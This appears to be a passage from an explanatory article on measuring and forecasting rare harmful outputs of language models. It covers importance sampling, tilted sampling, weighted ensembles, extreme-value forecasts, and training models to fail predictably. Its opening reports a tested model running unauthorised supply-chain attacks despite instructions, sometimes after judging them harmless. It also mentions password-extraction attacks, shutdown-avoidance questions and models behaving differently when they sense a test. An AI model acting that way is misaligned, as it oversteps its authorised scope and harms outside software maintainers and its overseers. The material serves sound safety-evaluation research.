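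In September, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but AISI ran a smaller set of tests on it, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such activity. It said the main limitation was that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

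Some of these attacks don't look like confusion. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless. It still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. If every run carried the same risk, Astra's error-incoherence would be 0.71 and Sol's 0.94, so by that measure most of the error would count as noise for both models. But a completed attack takes many steps that all serve one purpose, and Hägele and colleagues measured only consistency between runs, not consistency within a single run.

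By contrast, OpenAI's own results suggest that Astra is safer than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. In an earlier AISI test, Sol took only two unauthorised actions, and OpenAI reports that AISI thought unclear instructions about internet access might have contributed.

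The evidence suggests that neither description fits every failure. Ordinary mistakes on long tasks seem to vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Unauthorised actions in pursuit of a goal can be frequent in some situations, such as an impossible task with a score to win, but may still be very rare across a model's traffic as a whole. None of these rates applies directly to ordinary use, because the testers chose situations where they expected to learn something.

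### Which failures could the base model reveal?

A rare-event theory of the base model could predict some of the behaviours that reward training will make common. The formula for p\* gives the probability of a harmful behaviour after ideal training, given its base probability and the rewards that harmful answers receive. This prediction is most realistic when the behaviour is a short answer that the base model already gives often enough to study, and developers can run the reward function on examples. Best-of-n selection is even easier to predict, because it can raise the probability to at most n times the base probability, however the reward function scores harmful answers.

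Long tasks are much harder. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and the base model takes each one with probability 1% when it has the opportunity. It completes the attack with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. If training raises the probability of each step to 90%, the whole attack succeeds 12% of the time. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model is about 3.8 nats per step, which might not look alarming, but 76 nats in total. Nobody could learn much about the trained model by waiting for the base model to complete the attack. Studying the steps separately might work better, provided researchers knew in advance which steps to study.

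Developers also can't use the base model to find errors in a reward function they haven't written yet, or to learn what happens when hundreds of agents find a way to communicate. Those failures depend on the training and the surroundings as well as on the base model's tail. AISI found that information about past incidents helped it assess new models, but said that spotting failures with no precedent remains an open technical problem.

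Reward training also makes many harmful answers rarer, which is often its purpose. Dorman and colleagues point out that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and that later training makes these outputs rare. How rare the outputs become depends on how well that later training worked, so developers have to estimate their probability from the finished model.

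## Can biased sampling measure the probability of a rare output?

Suppose a trained model answers the same prompt n times, and each answer has a probability p of being harmful. As with tests on random inputs, the measured rate of harmful answers has a relative error of about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes 100/p answers, or 100 billion if the probability is one in a billion. If the probability is one in a million and we sample only 10,000 answers, we would measure a rate of zero 99% of the time, and otherwise a rate of at least one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

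Almost all of these answers are ordinary and reveal very little about the failures. Biased sampling instead makes failures common in the sample, then corrects for the bias. Several research groups published ways to do this for language models in 2026.

### Importance sampling

Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y, and let h(y) be 1 if y counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of P(y)h(y) over all possible answers. Now take any other distribution Q over answers, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) gives

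p = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y),

which is an average over answers drawn from Q. So we can draw n answers from Q, give each one the weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), and estimate p as

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ).

This method is called importance sampling. If Q can produce every failure that P can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is p.

Suppose only two answers count as failures, A with probability 8 × 10^−7 and B with probability 2 × 10^−7, so p is one in a million. A proposal that gives A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time produces a failure on half of its draws, and each failure has a weight of 2 × 10^−6. A hundred draws from this proposal estimate p to within about 10%. Direct sampling would need 100 million draws for the same accuracy.

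The ideal proposal is P(y)h(y)/p, the original model restricted to its failures. It gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, so every draw has a weight of exactly p and a single draw is enough. We can't construct it directly, because its formula contains the p we are trying to find. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show what goes wrong with other proposals by splitting the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

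Var(p̂)/p² = (1/n) [(1−r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the chance that a draw from Q is a failure, and χ² measures how much Q distorts the proportions among the failures. χ² is the average of (s_P/s_Q − 1)² over the failures that Q produces, where s_P and s_Q are a failure's shares of all failures under P and under Q. In the example, r is one half, and χ² is zero because Q keeps A four times as common as B.

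The tilted distribution in the proof of Cramér's theorem is a proposal of the same kind. It worked well for 50 failures in 1,000 trials because every sequence with 50 failures had the same weight.

### Long answers make the weights unstable

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one for each token:

w(y) = Π P(yₜ | earlier tokens) / Q(yₜ | earlier tokens).

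Small differences between the two models therefore multiply. Suppose that every answer from Q is a failure, and that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 4. If this logarithm is roughly normal, the relative variance of the weight is exp(4) − 1, or about 54, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 5,400 answers. Over 400 tokens, the variance is 16, and the same accuracy takes about 890 million answers. Like exp(Y) earlier, the weight does not self-average even though its logarithm does.

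A proposal can still change the token probabilities a great deal, as long as the changes balance out so that every failing answer has about the same weight. The hard part is finding such a proposal among all the ways of changing the probabilities at every point in every possible answer.

### Altering the model to get a proposal

Angell and colleagues create a proposal distribution by shifting the tested model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The shift makes the unwanted behaviour more common, but a large shift also makes the importance weights less even.

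They limit this in two ways. At each token they can mix the altered model with the original. If the original has a share α in the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. They can also switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. To choose the size of the shift, the mixture and the switching point, they draw trial answers for a tenth of the requests and pick the settings whose proposal is closest to the ideal one in KL divergence. They estimate that divergence by importance sampling too, so some of the trial answers must be failures.

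They tested the method on the same five models and 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment, with 1,000 biased samples per request. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and they could estimate probabilities of around 10^−4 from 500 biased samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. They also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in response to harmless questions, and the advantage over direct sampling was larger for the rarer behaviour.

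These checks are weak for low probabilities. One failure in 10,000 direct samples is consistent with any probability from about 2.5 × 10^−6 to 5.6 × 10^−4. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. A request with a true failure probability of 10^−5 has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stays, its direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

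Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights instead, by training a small set of added weights, and they need no examples of the failure to begin with. They use a guiding score that varies smoothly with the model's token probabilities and tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. Training repeats the following steps 300 times:

1. Draw 128 answers from the current proposal.
2. Adjust the added weights to raise the guiding score, minus a penalty for the KL divergence of the proposal from the original model.
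3. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights in the batch are too uneven, and weaken it if they are more even than necessary.

They then freeze the proposal and draw fresh answers for the estimate. The penalty uses KL divergence, even though χ² appears in the variance, because χ² is hard to measure from a batch. The largest contributions to χ² come from failures that the proposal almost never produces, so most batches miss them.

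Their main test is whether a chosen token appears anywhere in an answer of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but their probabilities can be calculated very accurately. At each position in an ordinary answer, the model assigns a probability to the chosen token, even if it goes on to write something else. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears or the answer ends gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that an answer contains the token. Every ordinary answer therefore contributes information, and about a million are enough to estimate a probability of 4 × 10^−9 to within 1%, even though the token would almost certainly appear in none of them.

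Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). They mainly compared methods by the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling needs about 3/p samples for an event of probability p, which gives a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. For events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7 in 50-token answers from GPT-2, direct sampling needed about 92 million samples on average, and the trained proposal needed about 1,100.

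Training a proposal takes as much time as drawing about 46,000 direct samples. Even including training time, biased sampling was about 950 times faster than direct sampling for these events. For estimates within a factor of about three, it was more than 800 times faster at each answer length. For common events, training takes more time than it saves. In one test, three common words had to appear in a given order, which happened in 0.26% of answers, and direct sampling was about 60 times faster.

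### Tilting whole texts

Dorman and colleagues avoid the product of token ratios by exponentially tilting the distribution of complete texts, using a score φ(y) and a strength k. If P_k is the tilted distribution and Z(k) is its normalising constant, the weight P(y)/P_k(y) is Z(k) exp(−kφ(y)), which depends on the text only through its score.

Testers cannot sample directly from the tilted distribution P_k, so they change one text repeatedly. Each step cuts the text at a random point and lets the original model write a new ending. If the score rises, the new text replaces the old one. If the score falls by d, the replacement happens with probability exp(−kd). After enough steps, the texts follow P_k. The method needs only the model's texts and their scores, so outside testers could use it without access to the model's weights.

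Dorman and colleagues can estimate the unknown constant Z(k) by combining runs with different values of k. Suppose the score is standard normal, as in the reward example. In ordinary sampling, 2.3% of texts score above 2. A run with k = 3 contains plenty of texts that score between 2 and 5, and weighting each by exp(−3φ) restores their original proportions. After this weighting, scores above 4 are about 720 times rarer than scores above 2, so their probability is about one in 32,000. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a method from computational chemistry, does this for all the runs at once by solving for the constants that make them consistent.

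They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories. For each measure, they generated about 400 million tokens with tilted sampling and about the same number directly. One measure was the total log-probability of a 100-token continuation. The other was a readability index, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

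Tilted sampling reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Both distributions were far from normal, so a bell curve fitted to ordinary texts would have been wrong in the tails. The samples also showed that when the model produces text that is extremely hard to read, it has often got stuck repeating a syllable rather than written long, learned sentences. In one story about a rhinoceros, the animal's name becomes "ru" repeated over and over. The model assigns quite high probability to much of this text once the repetition has begun, although nothing like it appears in the training stories.

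The two methods' estimates can be compared only where direct sampling found enough texts. Further into the tails, the evidence comes from the tilted runs. Doubling the length of these runs changed most estimates only slightly, but it changed a few in the tails by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. Dorman and colleagues take those few to be of the right order of magnitude.

### Copying promising beginnings

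Splitting uses the original model throughout but spends more computation on answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Suppose an answer must pass through six stages to reach a one-in-a-million failure, and has a 10% chance of reaching each stage from the one before. We start 1,000 answers, keep the 100 or so that reach the first stage, copy them to make 1,000 again, and repeat this for each later stage. Multiplying the six measured fractions gives an estimate of p with a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million answers to achieve the same error. This calculation assumes that all answers at a given stage have the same chance of reaching the next, which is rarely true of text.

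In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a version that doesn't need fixed stages. At several points during generation, they sort the unfinished answers into groups with similar prospects. They then copy or drop answers until every group has about the same number, sharing each group's total weight equally among its members. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out to be failures. It is unbiased however they form the groups, but a poor grouping can make it very noisy.

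For example, suppose 5 of 100 unfinished answers look promising. Resampling turns these 100 into 50 promising answers with a weight of 0.001 each and 50 unpromising ones with a weight of 0.019 each. If 10 of the promising answers become failures, together they add 0.01 to the estimate. But a single failure among the unpromising ones would add 0.019, so the grouping has to put most future failures in the promising group.

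Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a larger model related to Dorman and colleagues' model, using a classifier that scores stories for toxic language. For one prompt, they used direct sampling to estimate the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 × 10^−5. They ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. When they grouped unfinished stories by the classifier's score, the method was less efficient than direct sampling, with a gain of 0.38. Random grouping was worse, at 0.18. The score works poorly early on because it is hard to tell from a few harmless words how a story will end. Grouping by the model's internal activations at first, and by the score later, raised the gain to 2.16 in the best version they list for this prompt, but only to 1.01 in another.

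The average estimate from the best version was within 4% of the direct estimate. This agreement is partly luck, because the direct estimate is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples and has a relative error of about 28%.

| Method | Models and events | Rarest events checked | Gain over direct sampling | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues: tilted texts | TinyStories-8M; unusual readability or probability | No independent check in the far tail | Much narrower error ranges in the tails for the same number of tokens | Direct samples near typical values |
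| Angell and colleagues: shifted activations | Five chat models; harmful answers | About 10^−4 | 10–20 times fewer samples | 10,000 direct samples per request |
| Yang and colleagues: altered weights | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2; mostly chosen words | About 10^−9 | Over 800-fold in computing time below 10^−7 on GPT-2 | Accurate reference values |
| Liu and colleagues: weighted ensembles | TinyStories-33M and two chat models; toxic or harmful text | About 10^−5 | Up to 2.16-fold for the prompt above | About 13 direct hits for that prompt |

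### Where the results conflict

Yang and colleagues ran Dorman and colleagues' sampler on five of their own token events, with ten-token answers from GPT-2. The sampler used 128,000 texts per event and, by Yang and colleagues' accounting, 1.4 times as much computing time as their own method.

| True probability | Share of tilted texts containing the token | Tilted sampler's estimate | Estimate with altered weights |
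|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10^−4 | 1.0 × 10^−3 | 6.0 × 10^−4 | 6.2 × 10^−4 |
| 1.1 × 10^−5 | 6.7 × 10^−5 | 7.4 × 10^−6 | 7.5 × 10^−6 |
| 1.8 × 10^−6 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^−6 |
| 1.2 × 10^−7 | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10^−8 |
| 1.4 × 10^−8 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^−8 |

Yang and colleagues explain the zeros by noting that the tilted sampler changes one ending at a time, so it may never find a small, isolated set of texts.

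The tilt may also have been too weak. The score was the logarithm of the token's probability, averaged over the ten positions, and k ranged from 0.1 to 1. Suppose a text raises the token's probability at one position from 10^−8 to 10^−2. The logarithm there rises by 13.8, but the average rises by only 1.38, so even the strongest tilt makes such a text about four times as common. This fits the table, where tilting made the first two events about 2 and 6 times as common as in the original model. With increases this small, a sample of 128,000 texts would have a good chance of missing the third event and would almost certainly miss the last two.

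The tilted sampler can therefore fail badly with a fixed, untuned set of tilts where a trained proposal succeeds, but the comparison doesn't show that tilted sampling can't reach probabilities below 10^−5. A stronger tilt might have worked, or the sampler might have become stuck, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

Liu and colleagues' tests conflict with Angell and colleagues' results in a similar way. When Liu and colleagues ran the shifted-activation method on the toxic stories, its estimates varied so much between runs that its gain, calculated the same way as theirs, would be about 0.6. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, the method's average error was 31% to 129%, compared with 14% to 26% for Liu and colleagues' best method. But they averaged only five runs for each request, and for the request with the lowest probability, the direct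 estimate used as the reference has a relative error of about 20%.

Yang and colleagues in turn tried a form of resampling guided by their own score, and it did slightly worse than direct sampling on ten token events. In all these comparisons, researchers set up the rival method themselves and chose the task. The results show how sensitive the methods are to their settings but are weak evidence about which is best.

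### A proposal can miss the main way of failing

In the earlier example, the two failing answers, A and B, have probabilities 8 × 10^−7 and 2 × 10^−7. Suppose a proposal gives B half the time but A only once in 10,000 draws. With 100 draws, there is a 99% chance that A never appears. The estimate is then about 2 × 10^−7, a fifth of the true value, and repeated runs nearly always agree. In the other 1% of runs, A appears with a very large weight and the estimate is about 80 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but someone who does only a few runs will probably see only the consistent underestimates.

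Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with a token whose probability was about 10^−10. Their estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet this token showed the largest improvement over direct sampling by the usual measure, the average squared relative error. That measure penalises overestimates far more than underestimates, since an underestimate can't score above 1, while an estimate 100 times too high scores 9,801. Yang and colleagues therefore judge methods by how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the truth, and count an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

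That makes tests of a method fairer when the true probability is known, but it doesn't help a developer who has only the estimate. The usual warning signs can fail too. A sample can have even weights and still miss some failures, and Yang and colleagues note that a chain of tilted texts can pass the standard convergence test without reaching the event. Penalising KL divergence makes the proposal less likely to concentrate on a few failures, but it can't restore a kind of failure that the guiding score leaves out.

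An unbiased estimate of a rare output's probability gives a lower confidence bound on the true probability. The estimate can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. If one run gives an estimate of 10^−5, we can say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 5 × 10^−7. There is no similar upper bound, so biased sampling can show more easily that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

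### The search needs a guide

A method that looks for a failure nobody has seen needs a signal that it is getting closer. The perfect signal would be the probability that an unfinished answer will end in failure. But before the first token, that probability is p, so calculating the signal would already solve the problem.

Yang and colleagues reply that the guide can be much cruder than the definition of the failure. For the coding assistant that deletes files, the guide could be the probability of issuing a delete command. Many delete commands are harmless, and sampling those wastes some effort, but applying the exact definition of the failure removes them from the estimate. A guide that leaves out some failures is worse than one that includes harmless commands. If the assistant can also destroy files by overwriting them, a search for delete commands may miss those failures entirely.

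They tested the effect of a poor match by training a proposal to produce one token and using it to estimate the probabilities of other events. The error was lowest for the event the proposal was trained on, and grew when other tokens also counted or when the answer had to contain further tokens. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a model's internal activations can be a useful guide early in an answer, but the gain was only about twofold. Angell and colleagues' method requires examples of the behaviour, which may be easy to find for a familiar kind of harm but not for a new one.

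### False alarms can outnumber failures

Tests for harmful answers usually use another model as the judge, so biased sampling estimates how often the judge would flag an answer. If harmful answers have probability p, and the judge catches all of them but also flags a fraction f of harmless answers, the flagged rate is about p + f. With p at one in a million and f at one in 10,000, the flagged rate is 101 in a million, and 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. More samples or a better proposal would make the estimate of the flagged rate more precise, but it would still not be an estimate of p. Even the ideal proposal for estimating the flagged rate would draw harmless answers 99% of the time.

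Missed failures matter less here than false alarms. A judge that misses half the failures halves the estimate, while this false-alarm rate makes it about a hundred times too high.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that fallible judges are a source of error but don't measure the false-alarm rate at these low probabilities. Their repeated-sampling results for Olmo put a rough upper limit on that rate of about 2 in 100,000, assuming that every flag was a mistake and that mistakes were equally likely on every answer. The true rate may be much lower, but this limit is 20 times as large as a probability of one in a million, which is too high for measuring such a probability. To show that false alarms add less than 10% to it, a tester would need about 30 million harmless answers with no flags.

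Biased sampling produces flagged answers with little compute, so people could review a random selection of them, remove the false alarms and recalculate the estimate. This works well if a fair share of the flagged answers are real failures. If only 1% are, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to find 100.

A tester may also replace the judge or change its threshold. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story until the event was six to seven times as common. When they reused the original samples, their own methods had errors of 1% to 14%, while the two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low. They point out that an ideal proposal for the old event can't produce any of the newly included stories. Practical proposals usually can, and their estimates remain unbiased in principle, but the new stories may be so rare under the proposal that the estimate is unreliable.

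### The best-verified events are the easiest

The strongest results concern whether a particular token appears. These events suit the method unusually well because the guiding score is the average log-probability of that token, which is about as informative as a guiding score could be. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could check the answers, and they say that no benchmark of realistic failures with known probabilities exists yet.

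The harder tests gave smaller gains. Computing time fell 11-fold when three words had to appear in any order, which had a probability of 3.7 × 10^−6, and 35-fold when they had to appear in a given order, which had a probability of 1.25 × 10^−6. The event most like a judge's verdict was a simple classifier rating a ten-token text from GPT-2 as profane, with a probability of about 9 × 10^−5. The trained proposal needed 64 samples, compared with about 35,000 for direct sampling. But training the proposal takes longer than drawing 35,000 samples, so it saved no time overall at that level of accuracy.

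Gains may also shrink with larger models. For ten-token answers, the trained proposal needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2. Yang and colleagues think Gemma's larger vocabulary may be the reason. Their longest answers had 50 tokens, while an AI agent may write many thousands in one task. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to reasoning models and to conversations with several turns, but they haven't tested either extension. In both cases the weight would contain many more ratios, and a conversation would also need a simulated user.

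## Can failures at deployment scale be forecast from a small test?

Biased sampling can estimate how often a model answers one prompt harmfully. But after release, a model receives millions of different prompts, and some may be far more dangerous than any the testers tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompts after release will be. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities differ between prompts even if no answer in the test shows the behaviour, and the highest ones may indicate how fast the risk grows as more prompts arrive.

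### The largest of many draws

Extreme value theory describes the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Suppose the distribution has an exponential tail, so that each draw exceeds x with probability exp(−x). The chance that all n draws stay below log n + x is (1 − exp(−x)/n)^n, which tends to the Gumbel distribution, exp(−exp(−x)), as n grows. So the largest draw grows as log n, and its scatter around log n stays about the same size.

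The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if the largest draw has a limiting distribution at all, after suitable shifting and rescaling, that distribution takes one of three forms:

- Gumbel, exp(−exp(−x)), for tails that fall roughly exponentially, and also for normal and lognormal ones.
- Fréchet, exp(−x^(−a)) for positive x, for power-law tails such as the incident losses considered earlier.
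- Reverse Weibull, exp(−(−x)^a) for negative x, for many quantities with an upper limit, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Let S(x) be the fraction of draws above x. If the tail is exponential with scale β, then beyond some point

log S(x) = −(x − μ)/β

for some constant μ. This is a straight line in x, so making an event ten times rarer always adds the same amount, 2.3β, to x. We can therefore measure the line where draws are common and extend it to where they are rare. The table does this for four distributions, using the values that 1 draw in 100 and 1 in 1,000 exceed to forecast the value that 1 in 100,000 exceeds.

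| Distribution | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Forecast for 1 in 100,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 |
| Power law, S(x) = x^(−3) | 4.6 | 10 | 20.7 | 46.4 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.017 | 0.99999 |

The forecast for the power law is less than half the true value, and the forecast for the uniform distribution is an impossible value. The normal distribution has a Gumbel limit, but the line still overshoots the true value. A Gumbel limit guarantees only that log S gets straighter further into the tail, and a small test may not go far enough.

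### From ten prompts to a forecast

An elicitation probability p can't exceed 1, so its own tail can't be exponential. Jones and colleagues convert it to the score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit. They then make a forecast in four steps:

1. Find the score of each of the m test prompts.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and treat the i-th highest as the score that a fraction of about i/m of all prompts exceed.
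3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these fractions, as a function of the score, by least squares.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 scores above −3 and 1 in 1,000 scores above −2. The score rises by 1 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

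| Share of prompts | Score they exceed | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 6 × 10^−4 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 0.37 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures. Yet the line predicts that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include at least one prompt whose answers fail more than a third of the time.

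We can make two other forecasts from the same line. The first is that about 1 prompt in 230,000 will score above 0.37, the level above which a prompt fails more than half the time. The second is the total risk across prompts: if each of 100,000 prompts gets one answer, the line implies about 2.7 failures on average and a 93% chance of at least one. Most of this risk comes from prompts that usually get a safe answer. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous.

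Jones and colleagues use an analogy with the scaling laws for training to explain why this score might have a straight tail. In the example, −log p falls from 20 to 7.4, 2.7 and 1, shrinking by the same factor at each step. Similarly, the training loss falls as a power of the computation spent. The loss is also the negative logarithm of a probability, and searching more prompts for the worst one is a kind of optimisation. Since this is only an analogy, the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

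### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. In most of their tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the tested model would reply with one particular sentence containing the answer, which they could calculate without sampling replies. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made forecasts from the tail of a normal distribution fitted to all the scores.

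| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50. The normal distribution did worse on all three forecasts. Its fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, and a small mistake about how the scores spread out becomes a large mistake in the tail.

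The forecasts for the worst prompt were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error was lower in larger tests, between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000 prompts.

The forecasts were much better for less rare behaviours. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key word from the correct answer. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

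They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average forecast error was 0.19 orders of magnitude in cases where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option. Answers to these questions may not match what a model does in an open-ended task.

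The deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast. One is that the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a score keeps falling in a nearly straight line all the way to deployment scale. The other is that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will have the highest scores in deployment. They then split the error, meaning the forecast minus the highest score in deployment, into parts:

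error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy gap + remainder.

The rank term is noise from using only a few prompts, and it would exist even if the tail were perfectly straight. The highest of 1,000 scores is sometimes one that only 1 prompt in 10,000 would exceed, but the method always treats it as a 1-in-1,000 score. This makes the score appear to rise too quickly as prompts get rarer, so the forecast tends to be too high. In the worked example, with 1,000 test prompts and a deployment 100 times larger, Schwarzer and Niekum's formula gives an average forecast of about 0.9 when the true value is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.37.

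The bias grows as the extrapolation gets longer. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts for the worst prompt were too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum show that assigning slightly different fractions to the top ten scores can remove the average bias but not the scatter.

The curvature term comes from a tail that isn't straight. The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, as with a normal distribution, and too low if it is heavier, as with a power law.

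The occupancy gap appears when a test happens to include no prompts of a rare, dangerous kind. Suppose that 1 prompt in 20,000 contains a trigger that makes the model fail every time. With a test of 1,000 prompts and a deployment of 100,000, there is a 94% chance that the trigger is absent from the test but appears in deployment, usually about five times. If the ordinary prompts are very safe, the fitted line might predict that the highest failure probability in deployment is 10^−13 when it is actually 1. The top ten test scores would be the same whether or not the trigger existed, so no curve fitted to them could reveal it.

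Large-deviations theory has the same limitation. If we estimated the distribution for Cramér's theorem from the same 1,000 prompts, the trigger would be missing from that calculation. Extreme value theory needs less information, because it takes the slope of the tail from the highest test scores, but both theories rely on the tail continuing in a regular way.

### The tails of real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for these errors in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For prompts marked as toxic, they computed the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

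In a separate analysis, they used 5,000 prompts to forecast the highest value of each of several other scores among 50,000 prompts. They measured the error in units of the tail's local slope. A perfectly straight tail would give an average error of +0.79 in these units.

| Score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity, as rated by a classifier | +2.46 |
| Length of the reply | +1.85 |
| Average negative log-probability per token | +0.83 |
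| Probability of an offensive first word | +0.35 |
| Total negative log-probability of the reply | −0.66 |

Toxicity and length seem to approach an upper limit, so the line overshoots as it did for the uniform distribution. The forecast for an offensive first word was slightly too high here but too low in the test of eleven models, which used a different number of prompts and fitted the line to a different number of top scores. A developer therefore can't rely on the usual overestimate of risk as a safety margin.

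### Training a model to fail predictably

No forecaster can infer a trigger from prompts unrelated to it, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its prediction is from the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the error.

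The forecast can also become more accurate because the model has become more dangerous. In one demonstration without a safeguard against this, the forecast probability for the worst prompt was 0.35 before training, while the true probability was 0.93. After training, the forecast was 0.978 and the true probability was 0.983. In the main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore ignore any adjustment that would raise a prompt's score.

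In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a search algorithm optimised to extract the password, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained a few. On passwords the model hadn't seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to leak less reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the original forecast with a formula fitted to other passwords. The method reduced the worst-case risk about as much as direct training did, but changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much.

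The second experiment used a small program that learned to cross an 8-by-8 grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 1 in 650 had many. Schwarzer and Niekum's method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to make the program perform better. When they also applied a correction formula to each forecast, their method cut the error by a factor of 52 and ordinary training cut it by a factor of 26.

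The gains were smaller elsewhere. In three runs of the password game with a model of 8 billion weights, the error fell by a factor of only about 1.4, partly because the original forecast was already better. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3.

In both main experiments, the training data contained the same rare kind of case as the final test. The results show that the improvement carries over to new passwords and new layouts, but not that it would carry over to a new kind of attack. A developer who doesn't know that a trigger exists could include it in the training data only by luck.

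### When the prompts change

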